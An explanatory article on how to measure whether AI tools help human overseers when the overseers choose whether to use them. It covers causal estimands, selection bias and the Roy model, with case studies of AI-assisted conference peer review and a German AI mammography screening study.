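# Evaluating AI assistance for human overseers when overseers choose their own tools

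## What does it mean to say that an AI tool helps a human overseer?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. An overseer is someone who reads a model's code, verifies its factual claims or goes through the record of an AI agent's actions, and then gives a judgement. Many of the tools for this work are themselves AI systems, and overseers increasingly decide for themselves whether to use one, as do radiologists, journal referees and programmers checking a colleague's changes. This choice makes it harder to tell whether a tool works, because the people who use it may differ from those who don't, and may use it only for particular cases.

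### Oversight and the help on offer

Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" in two senses, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets side by side. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about making good use of limited human oversight when training a model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight" for this second sense because "scalable" can suggest mere volume. Overseers often lack both the time and the ability to check a system's work, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points both to agents that act faster than a person can review and to work outside the reviewer's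 expertise. A tool may help with only one of these problems. For example, a summary could halve reading time without changing accuracy, so a claim that a tool "helps" means little unless it specifies which outcome improves.

The simplest kind of help is a chat assistant. Bowman and colleagues let participants question a language model however they liked before answering hard exam and reading questions. A critique model has the narrower job of taking a question and an answer and commenting on the faults it finds. OpenAI's CriticGPT does this for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge weighs the arguments instead of working through the task. The hope is to give a model accurate training supervision even on tasks too complex for people to verify directly, which is how *Avoiding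 Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the general problem. Interpretability tools show the overseer some of the model's internal computation, which Bowman's participants could not inspect. Review assistants gather evidence or draft comments for a person who still has to sign off. Jain and colleagues built one for fact-checking.

It is still unclear how much any of this helps. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The experiments also disagree, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall advantage for the simple protocols it tested. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things.

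### Access, use and manner of use

Suppose a company buys a critique model for its reviewers. The reviewers now have access to the tool, but they still decide whether to open it (use) and what to do with its comments (manner of use). A researcher can vary access, use, or manner of use, and a result about one need not hold for another.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a company, WirelessCar Sweden, that allows some development teams to use AI but not others. Developers on the permitted teams have access to AI but can still review by hand. The study recommends that review assistants support both proactive and reactive modes. In proactive mode the assistant comments without being asked, so having access is almost the same as using it, but in reactive mode the developer has to ask for comments and may never do so.

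The gap between access and use can also hide inside a carefully run experiment. Jain and colleagues put nine versions of their assistant in front of different groups of raters. One version showed opposing AI arguments and another showed only search results. With either of these, raters did about as well as unaided raters, both where the AI's own verdict was right and where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues thought it possible that the raters had simply ignored what was on the screen. If they did, the experiment measured the effect of access to those two versions and leaves the effect of using them unknown. (The nine versions are also a warning against speaking of "the assistant" as one thing. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy; a version that added the model's reasoning and verdict led raters to follow it into error.)

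McAleese and colleagues came close to holding use of the tool constant. They filled in the response box with CriticGPT's comments before the contractor began, so nobody could avoid seeing them. Contractors still used the comments in different ways. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded comments or added their own. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) hints at how the way people use AI assistance can affect their judgement. Four people who rated a conference submission from the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first assessment one reads. Four ratings are too few to establish this, and agreement among reviewers does not show that their ratings are accurate.

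### Choosing once, or choosing on every case

An overseer may decide once whether to use a tool at all, or decide case by case, for example by consulting a critique model only when the code uses an unfamiliar library. Recchia and colleagues suspect something similar to case-by-case choice in Bowman's data. Participants may have answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, which would raise the team's score above that of the human or the model alone without making anyone better at catching the model's mistakes.

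Experimenters choose between the same two levels when they assign a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them laboratory studies and more than half in medicine. Experimenters randomized decision-makers in 189 trials (69%) and single decisions in 52 (19%). An AI tool searched for and screened the review's trials, and one person corrected the extracted data by hand, so these shares are approximate.

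A bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, is an example of the second design. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomized from case to case whether a judge received an algorithm's recommendation. Receiving it raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, so at most hearings the decision would probably have been the same either way. Wang and Baiocchi call the exceptions "yielding" decisions, in which the person follows a recommendation they would have departed from if they hadn't seen it. Random assignment determines whether the judge receives the advice, but the judge still decides whether to yield to it.

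### Two results for every reviewer

Statisticians define a tool's effect on an overseer as Y1 − Y0, where Y1 is the result the overseer would get with the tool and Y0 is the result the same overseer would get on the same work without it. Y1 and Y0 are called potential outcomes because both are possible beforehand. Only one of them happens, so nobody can observe both for the same overseer. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

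Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so an evaluation needs to specify what the overseer can use in place of the tool. The unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments could still search the web. Without web search, Y0 would presumably have been lower, and the same assistant would have looked more useful. Writing a single Y0 for a case also assumes that the overseer's unaided performance doesn't depend on whether they had the tool on earlier cases. It might, since people learn from a tool and also come to rely on it. Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review looked for changes of this sort.

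As a running example to illustrate these definitions, imagined researchers plant errors in AI-written work and measure the percentage that a reviewer catches. McAleese and colleagues used a similar method, paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and record what they had done. Planting errors lets researchers know what there is to find. However, McAleese's planted bugs were harder to spot than bugs that raters had already found in ordinary model output, and a catch rate doesn't include false alarms, which the team had to count separately.

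The reviewers come in three types:

| Type | Share of reviewers | Caught without the tool (Y0) | Caught with the tool (Y1) | Effect (Y1 − Y0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| B | 30% | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| C | 30% | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Everyone | 100% | 67 | 75.5 | +8.5 |

Type B reviewers are weak on their own and gain a great deal from the tool. Type C reviewers are the best of the three unaided, and the tool makes them worse. Results from two studies make Type C plausible. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of raters after the raters had more practice, the version of the assistant with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy. In each of Bowman's two tasks, one participant in five working alone beat the model's best result.

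### Four averages and the questions they answer

Nobody can observe Y1 − Y0 for a single reviewer, so researchers estimate its average over a population. Greifer and Stuart (2021), in *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies*, describe an estimand, the quantity a study tries to estimate, as a causal effect for a specific target population.

The average effect, or ATE (average treatment effect), covers everyone:

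ATE = E[Y1 − Y0]

where E means the average over all the reviewers and cases in the study. In the example, everyone unaided averages 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 67, everyone aided averages 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.3 × 70 = 75.5, and the ATE is 8.5 points. It answers the question a manager faces when choosing between a tool for all and a tool for none. Lecture slides on treatment effects, *MTE as Generator* (2023), spell out the condition, which is full compliance: everyone who gets the tool uses it.

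Often the choice is a different one, because the tool is already there and optional. Let D = 1 for a reviewer who would choose the tool if free to, and D = 0 for one who would not. The effect on choosers, or ATT (average treatment effect on the treated), and the effect on decliners, or ATU (on the untreated), are then

ATT = E[Y1 − Y0 | D = 1]

ATU = E[Y1 − Y0 | D = 0]

where the bar means "among those with". The ATT gives the loss, per chooser, from withdrawing an optional tool. The ATU gives the gain or loss, per decliner, from making it compulsory; *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025), which calls it the ATC, recommends it for planning the expansion of a programme to people now outside it. If p is the share of choosers, the three averages fit together as

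ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

The tutorial *Demystifying causal inference estimands* (2024) calculates these averages for eight imaginary people, half of whom take a treatment. The average effect is 8.75 for those who take it, 1.25 for the rest, and 5 overall. The averages can also differ in sign. In an illustration by Heckman, Urzua and Vytlacil (2021), in *Roy Models of Policy*, people take up an option when their gain from it exceeds its cost. Those who choose it gain 2.666 on average, those who decline would lose 0.632, and the ATE is 0.2. Someone might drop the option as nearly worthless if they knew only the ATE, or force it on people it would harm if they knew only the ATT. The table of reviewer types gives an ATE of 8.5 but not the ATT or ATU, which depend on which reviewers would choose the tool.

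The effect of the offer, usually called the intention-to-treat effect or ITT, belongs to access and not to use. Let Z = 1 for reviewers to whom the experimenters, by lot, offer the tool, and Z = 0 for the others. Then

ITT = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

where Y is the result that each reviewer actually gets. Everyone in the offered group counts, including those who never open the tool, and for that reason, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes, ITT estimates usually come out smaller than estimates per use. This is the right number for an organization deciding whether to make a tool available and let people respond as they will. It is also tied to the circumstances of the trial. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) describes it as the effect of assignment under whatever adherence happened to occur, and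 *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) warns that it may be a poor guide once the incentives to take up the treatment change. A trial in which half the reviewers shrugged at the offer would give a poor forecast for a firm where managers press everyone to accept.

### What free choice leaves unseen

An organization that simply lets its reviewers choose learns one number about each of them. With D now marking actual use, the result on record is

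Y = Y1 × D + Y0 × (1 − D)

so a type B reviewer who uses the tool enters the records at 75, and the 50 appears nowhere. An experimenter who assigns the tool by lot also loses one of the two results for every reviewer, but there chance decides which. Under free choice the reviewer decides, perhaps with some idea of both. *Sharp bounds and testability of a Roy model of STEM major choices* (2017) starts from the starkest version, in which people know exactly what they would achieve under each option and take the better one. A reviewer like that who picks up the tool thereby reveals that the missing unaided result is lower than the one on record, and a reviewer who declines it reveals the same about the missing aided result. Real reviewers know themselves less well, and they care about time and effort as well as errors caught, so their choices are much weaker evidence. But if they have even a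 rough sense of where the tool helps them, the choice carries information about both results, including the one that nobody sees.

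## Why is it misleading to compare overseers who use a tool with those who do not?

When a tool is optional, the difference in performance between reviewers who use it and reviewers who don't combines the tool's effect on its users with any difference that would have existed without the tool. That existing difference can be large enough to make a helpful tool look harmful, or the reverse.

### Splitting the difference

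The records contain the average aided result of the users and the average unaided result of the non-users. The raw difference between the groups is therefore

E[Y1 | D = 1] − E[Y0 | D = 0]

Now subtract and add the users' unaided average, E[Y0 | D = 1], which nobody observes. The total stays the same, but the terms fall into two groups:

raw difference = (E[Y1 | D = 1] − E[Y0 | D = 1]) + (E[Y0 | D = 1] − E[Y0 | D = 0])

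The first bracket is the ATT, the tool's average effect on the overseers who chose it. The second, which economists call selection bias, is the difference between how users and non-users would perform if neither group had the tool. It is zero only if the two groups would have done equally well unaided, and the organization can't check that from its records.

Selection bias can arise even when the tool helps by the same amount in every case. Suppose a reviewer catches 85% of the errors in easy cases and 55% in hard ones, and the tool adds 10 percentage points to both. If the reviewer uses it only for hard cases, they catch 65% of the errors with the tool and 85% without it. The raw difference is −20 points, the sum of an effect of +10 and a selection bias of −30.

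Where effects do vary, a raw difference can miss the ATE for one more reason. With p as the share of choosers,

raw difference = ATE + selection bias + (1 − p) × (ATT − ATU)

The last term is there because the people who chose the tool may gain more from it, or less, than the people who declined.

### Two ways of choosing

The running example, in which the tool adds 10 points for type A reviewers and 25 for type B but subtracts 10 for type C, shows how misleading this comparison can be.

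If reviewers know how the tool affects them and use it only when it helps them, types A and B choose it and type C declines. This is selection on gains. If confidence drives the choice instead, types A and C use the tool, because they know they are good at the work and trust themselves to tell its good comments from its bad ones. Type B reviewers feel that the work is beyond them and don't use it.

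| | A and B choose | A and C choose |
|---|---|---|
| Users' average, with the tool | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Non-users' average, without it | 80 | 50 |
| Raw difference | −2.1 | +25.7 |
| Effect on choosers (ATT) | +16.4 | +1.4 |
| Selection bias | −18.6 | +24.3 |
| Effect on decliners (ATU) | −10 | +25 |
| Average effect (ATE) | +8.5 | +8.5 |

The ATE is 8.5 in both columns because the choice rule doesn't change what the tool does for anyone. In the first column, a manager would see users catching slightly fewer errors than non-users, and might cancel a tool that gives its users 16.4 points. In the second column, the manager would see users ahead by 25.7 points, but they would have had nearly all of that lead without the tool, and the people who would gain 25 points from it aren't using it.

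Take-up is 70% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which rule applies. We can't use the raw difference either, because a tool that lowered everyone's catch rate by 2.1 points would also produce a difference of −2.1 points if users and non-users were equally skilled.

### Hunters and fishermen

The economist A. D. Roy set out this problem in a 1951 paper about earnings. Economists at the time presumed that the gap in average earnings between two occupations showed what a worker would gain by switching (Autor, 2003, *Self-Selection*). Roy imagined people who could either hunt rabbits or catch fish, and who chose whichever paid them more. The wage gap between hunters and fishermen then reflects both a real difference in what the occupations pay and who went into each (Williams, 2015, *Self-selection*).

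*The Roy Model* (Taber, 2015) gives a simple example of why such comparisons mislead. Everyone who hunts catches the same number of rabbits, but people differ widely in how well they fish. People fish if they can earn more that way than by hunting, and otherwise they hunt. Every fisherman therefore earns more than every hunter. Yet no hunter would earn more by switching to fishing, and most would earn less.

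Taber puts Roy's question as whether the best hunters hunt and the best fishermen fish, which is not always the case. Suppose the same people are good at both, and skill increases a catch of fish by a larger proportion than a catch of rabbits. The best hunters then go fishing because they earn more there, and the hunters who remain are the less skilled ones. The choice depends on comparative advantage, which is how much better a person does in one occupation than in the other, and this can lead people away from the occupation in which they outperform most rivals.

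Roy argued almost entirely in words. Tinbergen (1955), in *Letter to A.D. Roy*, asked whether there was "a version of the mathematics" behind Roy's hunters and fishermen. The version that economists now teach comes from Borjas (1987), in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants*, although Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, thinks that Willis and Rosen may have written down a formal Roy model first, in 1979. In Borjas's model, people choose between staying in their home country and paying the cost of a move to the United States. The same mathematics fits a reviewer who chooses between working unaided (staying) and working with the tool (moving).

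### The normal version

Write a reviewer's two potential outcomes as

Y0 = μ0 + ε0 and Y1 = μ1 + ε1

where μ0 and μ1 are the averages over all reviewers, and ε0 and ε1 are one reviewer's departures from them. The departures follow a joint normal distribution (two bell curves that may be correlated), with standard deviations σ0 and σ1 and correlation ρ. The reviewer's gain from the tool is μ1 − μ0 + ν, where ν = ε1 − ε0 is the personal part. Its standard deviation is

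σν = √(σ0² + σ1² − 2ρσ0σ1)

The reviewer chooses the tool if Y1 − Y0 exceeds a cost c, which stands for the time and trouble of using it, expressed in points of catch rate. This happens when ν/σν is greater than

z = (c − (μ1 − μ0)) / σν

so the share of reviewers who choose the tool is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. One more ingredient is the average of a standard normal variable among values above z. Statisticians call it the inverse Mills ratio, and it equals λ(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where φ is the height of the bell curve. It is always positive. Following the derivation in Autor's 2003 notes, the mean gain among choosers is

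E[Y1 − Y0 | D = 1] = μ1 − μ0 + σν × λ(z)

and their mean unaided skill is

E[Y0 | D = 1] = μ0 + (σ0σ1/σν) × (ρ − σ0/σ1) × λ(z)

The first formula adds a positive term to the average gain, so reviewers who choose the tool always gain more from it than the average reviewer. This term is larger when reviewers differ more in how much they gain.

By the second formula, choosers are stronger than average without the tool if ρ is greater than σ0/σ1, and weaker if it is smaller. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, choosers can be stronger only if σ1 is greater than σ0, which means that reviewers differ more with the tool than without it. An interpretability tool that takes expertise to read might have this effect. A tool that brings everybody to a similar level has the opposite effect, because weak reviewers gain the most from it and strong reviewers don't use it. The raw difference then understates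 how much the tool helps its users.

Autor distinguishes three patterns of sorting, which carry over as follows:

- If σ1 > σ0 and ρ > σ0/σ1, choosers are above average both unaided and aided. The tool magnifies a skill they already have.
- If σ0 > σ1 and ρ > σ1/σ0, choosers are below average both unaided and aided. The tool shelters weak reviewers from their weakness without making them the best.
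- If ρ is smaller than both ratios, choosers are below average unaided and above average aided. Working with the tool calls on a different skill.

When people choose by their gains, the running example follows the last of these patterns. Types A and B together average 61.4 unaided, below the overall average of 67, and 77.9 aided, above the overall average of 75.5. A fourth pattern, in which people who are above average unaided choose a tool and are below average with it, can't occur if people choose by their gains.

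The raw difference between users and non-users can change sign with the spread of performance, even when take-up, the ATE and the ATT stay the same. Suppose the tool improves performance by 5 points on average, reviewers choose it if they would gain more than 5 points, and performance with the tool and performance without it have a correlation of ρ = 0.8. Half the reviewers then choose the tool. If the standard deviation of performance is 10 without the tool and 5 with it, choosers gain 10.4 points on average, but users score 3.9 points lower than non-users. If the standard deviations are swapped, choosers still gain 10.4 points on average, but users score 13.9 points higher than non-users.

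The bell curve is assumed here for convenience, and it can only approximate the distribution of a catch rate, which must lie between 0 and 100. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of the original model's major implications hold even without a bell curve, as long as skill differences are log concave, which is true of many single-peaked distributions, including the normal. A more practical difficulty is that an evaluator doesn't know μ0, μ1 or ρ. Autor points out that without them, an evaluator can learn nothing about who selected into which group by comparing observed averages.

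### When people choose for other reasons

Roy's hunters know exactly what they would catch. The generalized Roy model drops this assumption and lets costs differ from person to person. In the version that Heckman (2023), in *Overview*, presents, people choose the option with the highest expected result after costs, given the information they have. For a reviewer deciding about a tool, this becomes

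D = 1 if E[Y1 − Y0 | I] > C

where I is what the reviewer knows when choosing and C is that reviewer's own cost. Heckman notes that people may regret such choices afterwards. A reviewer who has seen the tool only in a polished demonstration may expect far too much of it.

C, the cost of using a tool, can include more than money. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models workers who decide for themselves whether to use an AI tool, where C is the time they spend supervising it. A tool can be better than a worker at some mix of tasks and still not be worth using if doing more of those tasks would add little to the worker's output. For example, a critique model that is excellent at finding style problems is of little use to a reviewer who needs help with security flaws. Two equally skilled reviewers could therefore make different choices because their jobs differ.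 C also includes habit and pressure from a manager, and that pressure can make C negative.

The confidence rule from the running example fits this wider model but not Roy's. Type C reviewers lose 10 points by using the tool, so they must overrate it or have some strong reason to use it anyway. Type B reviewers pass up 25 points, so they must underrate it or find it very burdensome to use. How often real overseers make such errors has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the algebra.

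Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2015), in *From LATE to MTE*, describe the decision to take a treatment as depending on the encouragement a person receives and that person's "resistance", an unobserved distaste for the treatment. They also note that the ATE, ATT and ATU are equal when people don't select on their gains, perhaps because they don't know them or don't act on them. Even then, comparing users with non-users would not be safe, because this condition concerns Y1 − Y0, while selection bias concerns Y0 alone. If reviewers take up a tool purely out of habit, and the habit is more common among experienced reviewers, the raw difference between users and non-users still includes the effect of experience.

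### AI-assisted peer review

Peer review at machine learning conferences is a natural place to look for these problems, because reviewers decide privately whether to use AI and researchers can see thousands of their scores. The researchers can't see who used AI, so they infer it from the text of the reviews.

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They ran 28,028 reviews of 7,404 submissions through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. To estimate false alarms, they also ran it on reviews from 2018 to 2023, almost all written before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged 1.7% of them. After subtracting that rate, they concluded that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. This is a lower bound because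 they did not correct for assisted reviews that the detector missed.

Comparing all assisted reviews with all unassisted ones would have mixed up the effect of using AI with differences between the papers reviewed, so Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores in a pair differed, the assisted one was higher in an estimated 53.4% of pairs. The journal version, by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), uses open-source AI detectors as well as a commercial one and reports the same figures.

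A little algebra shows what the same-paper design achieves. Suppose a reviewer's unaided score is q + l, where q is the quality of the paper and l is the reviewer's leniency, and suppose that using AI changes the score by d. For a user u and a non-user n who review the same paper, the difference in scores is

(q + l_u + d_u) − (q + l_n) = d_u + (l_u − l_n)

Comparing an AI user with a non-user on the same paper controls for the paper's quality, however hard that is to measure, and for anything else about the paper that affects both reviewers equally. It doesn't control for differences in the reviewers' leniency. If generous or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI, some or all of the 0.14-point difference would have existed without it. Reviewers also bid for the papers they want, so the two reviewers may differ in expertise even on the same paper.

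Russo Latona and colleagues also studied acceptance decisions by pairing each paper that had exactly one assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews and identical scores from all but one reviewer. Papers with an assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if their other scores averaged between 5 and 6, close to the acceptance threshold. The matching removes differences in how the other reviewers rated the papers and reduces differences in subject. It can't remove differences in quality that those reviewers missed, and it doesn't control for how lenient the remaining reviewer was.

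How much this matters depends on the question the study is meant to answer. An author wants to know what happens to a paper assigned to a reviewer who uses AI, and doesn't care whether the extra points come from the software or from the sort of person who uses it. When reviewers are assigned to papers reasonably haphazardly, the study answers that question fairly well. A conference deciding whether to ban AI assistance needs to know d, the change in a given reviewer's score, because the same reviewers would work unaided after a ban.

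GPTZero flagged 4,887 reviews as AI-assisted, of which about 460 were probably false alarms, and it missed an unknown number of assisted reviews, which ended up in the comparison group. If these errors are unrelated to the scores, they make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The detector also can't distinguish a reviewer who used AI to polish a finished review from one who had AI write it. The study compares scores, so it doesn't show whether assisted reviewers judged the papers any better or worse.

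### A preference that mostly disappeared

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) asked whether reviewers who use AI are especially lenient toward papers written with AI. They collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences and classified a text as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that AI had produced over 15% of it. Their main estimates come from ICLR in 2024 and 2025 because the other two conferences keep most rejected papers private.

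AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers, mostly because the two kinds of review covered different papers. Assisted reviews scored papers written without AI 0.25 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The gap between these differences was 0.376 points after adjusting for research area. When Sharma and colleagues restricted the comparison to the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, the gap fell to 0.096 points (p = 0.058).

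Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent preference for AI-assisted papers to the mix of papers in the pool. Assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than other reviews to weak papers and about as strict toward good ones. AI-assisted papers were also more common among weak papers, making up 6.2% of those that a separate human reviewer had scored 3 or below and 2.2% of those scored 8 or above. General leniency toward weak papers therefore looked like a preference for AI-assisted ones. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the same-paper comparison within four bands of quality, they found no significant extra favour in any of them. But each band contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest preference, and a regression across papers still found one in the middle of the quality range.

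The same change of method barely changed the estimate of general leniency. For papers written without AI, scores from assisted reviews were 0.253 points higher in the regression and 0.244 points higher in the same-paper comparison. So differences between papers explain most of the apparent favouritism but hardly any of the leniency, which must come from the AI, from the reviewers who use it, or from both. Sharma and colleagues describe the same-paper comparison as showing both potential outcomes for one paper. That is true only if reviewers are interchangeable, because the two scores come from different people and neither person's score under the other condition is on record.

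One way to remove the effect of reviewers choosing whether to use AI is to have the AI review papers alone. Sharma and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a random sample of papers. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. At ICLR 2025, it scored papers written without AI 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did. These results make it plausible that AI raises scores for weak papers. They don't show how much an AI-drafted review affects the score given by a person who reads it first, which is what a conference would need to know.

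Metareviews, in which a senior reviewer weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, show how an association can be badly misleading about a tool's effect. Given the same average score and the same level of disagreement among reviewers, papers with an AI-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. Yet GPT-4o was much harsher than people when it wrote metareviews by itself. It recommended accepting 19% of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, while the conference had accepted 47%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that lenient metareviewers may be keener on AI, or that metareviewers may use AI to write up acceptances but write rejections themselves, because rejections need more careful argument. In the second case, metareviewers decide before they use the tool, so the association would appear even if AI had never changed a decision.

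## Can statistical adjustment repair a study in which overseers chose?

Researchers can adjust only for the differences between users and non-users that they recorded. In a German study of breast cancer screening, researchers learned during the study what some radiologists were reacting to when they chose the AI tool. They had that information for every woman screened, so they could adjust for it.

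### Radiologists who switched software

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compares screening with and without AI at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study, known as PRAIM, covers 119 radiologists and 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds the images suspicious, a consensus conference discusses the case and may recall the woman for further tests.

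The AI came as part of the German company Vara's viewer, the software radiologists use to read images and submit reports. It has two features. One puts a "normal" tag in the worklist next to examinations with a very low suspicion score. The other, called the safety net, applies to examinations with a very high score. The radiologist first reads these without help. Only if they judge the images unsuspicious does an alert appear, which marks the suspicious region and prompts them to reconsider.

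Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their old one. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the study mostly measures what happens when one reader of a pair has help.

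In feedback sessions during data collection, the researchers learned that some radiologists were choosing their viewer based on the tag. They read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, which could list them one after another for quick reading, and then switched to the old software for the rest. They had practical reasons for switching. Suspicious cases go to a consensus conference, where the readers' annotations display easily only if everyone used the same viewer. Until an update during the study, the AI viewer also lacked synchronized zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps with suspicious cases.

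This is selection by case, in the opposite direction to the earlier example of a reviewer who saves the tool for hard cases. In the AI group, 59.4% of examinations had the "normal" tag, against 53.3% in the control group. The tag is a strong predictor of cancer. In the study, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations with the tag (0.17 per 1,000) and 2,836 among the other 199,763 (14.2 per 1,000). A group with a slightly higher share of "normal" examinations therefore has noticeably fewer cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that a gap in use of 61.7% against 66.8% between the two kinds of examination would produce a 13.6% difference in detection rates even if the AI had no effect, and they had to change their analysis plan.

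### Propensity scores and overlap weights

The new plan rests on the propensity score, which is the probability that a case gets the treatment, given what the researchers know about it:

e(X) = P(D = 1 | X)

Here D = 1 means the examination is in the AI group, and X is its recorded characteristics. Eisemann and colleagues used two characteristics: the AI tag (normal or not) and the "reader set", the specific radiologists who read the examination. There were 547 reader sets. They used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate a propensity score for each examination from these two characteristics.

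The older way to use such scores is inverse probability weighting. It gives each treated case a weight of 1/e(X) and each untreated case a weight of 1/(1 − e(X)), so that cases that are rare in their group represent the many similar ones in the other group. This estimates the ATE, the average effect over everyone, but the estimate becomes unstable when scores are close to 0 or 1. If a reader set uses the AI viewer for 99 examinations out of 100, the remaining examination gets a weight of 100, and a single cancer there can change the result. Some reader sets in PRAIM usually used the viewer and others rarely did.

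Overlap weighting, which Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, developed into a general method, avoids this by weighting each case by its probability of ending up in the *other* group:

weight = 1 − e(X) in the AI group, and e(X) in the control group

Suppose three reader sets each read 100 examinations and differ in how often they use the AI viewer.

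| Propensity score | AI examinations × weight | Control examinations × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 |
| 0.1 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |

Weighting makes each reader set count equally in the two groups, so a difference in skill between the sets no longer looks like an effect of the AI. No examination gets a weight above 1. The researchers then compare the weighted detection rates.

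The table also shows whose effect this is. The reader set that divides its work evenly counts almost three times as much as either of the others, and a set that always or never uses the AI viewer counts for nothing. In general a case counts in proportion to e(X)(1 − e(X)), which is largest at a score of one half, and the method estimates

ATO = E[e(X)(1 − e(X))(Y1 − Y0)] / E[e(X)(1 − e(X))]

where ATO stands for the average treatment effect in the overlap population. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, defend this choice on the ground that evidence is most useful for patients who could plausibly get either treatment. In medicine that is often reasonable, because doctors are already fairly sure about the others. It is less convincing for PRAIM, where an examination falls in the overlap largely because of its readers' software habits and not because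 anyone doubted what was best for the woman. A screening programme thinking of making the viewer compulsory would want to know about the radiologists who avoid it, and they carry little weight in the estimate.

Li and colleagues show that the ATO is close to the ATT when few cases get the treatment, and close to the ATE when the two groups are similar in size and make-up. There may also be no overlap population. If type A and B reviewers in the running example always use the tool and type C reviewers never do, a researcher who knows everyone's type will find only scores of 0 and 1, and will have no users and non-users of the same type to compare.

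### What the adjustment changed

Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a 17.6% increase with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It makes sense that adjustment widened the gap, because the AI group's larger share of "normal" examinations had lowered its rate.

Anyone can do part of this adjustment by hand, using the published counts of cancers and recalls for each of the two tags to calculate what each group's rates would have been if both groups had had the same mix of tags. The rows marked "tag only" show the results. The other rates are from Eisemann and colleagues.

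| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +7.7% |
| Cancers found, tag only | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers found, tag and reader set | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, tag only | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Women recalled, tag and reader set | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

For recalls, adjusting for the reader set matters far more than adjusting for the tag. With no adjustment, or with adjustment for the tag alone, the AI appears to send many more women for further tests. After adjustment for who read the images, the extra recalls disappear (the interval runs from −6.5% to +1.7%), apparently because the readers who used the AI viewer most were also readers who recall a lot of women. A study that recorded the tag but not the readers would have got recall badly wrong,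 and nobody could have detected the error from its data.

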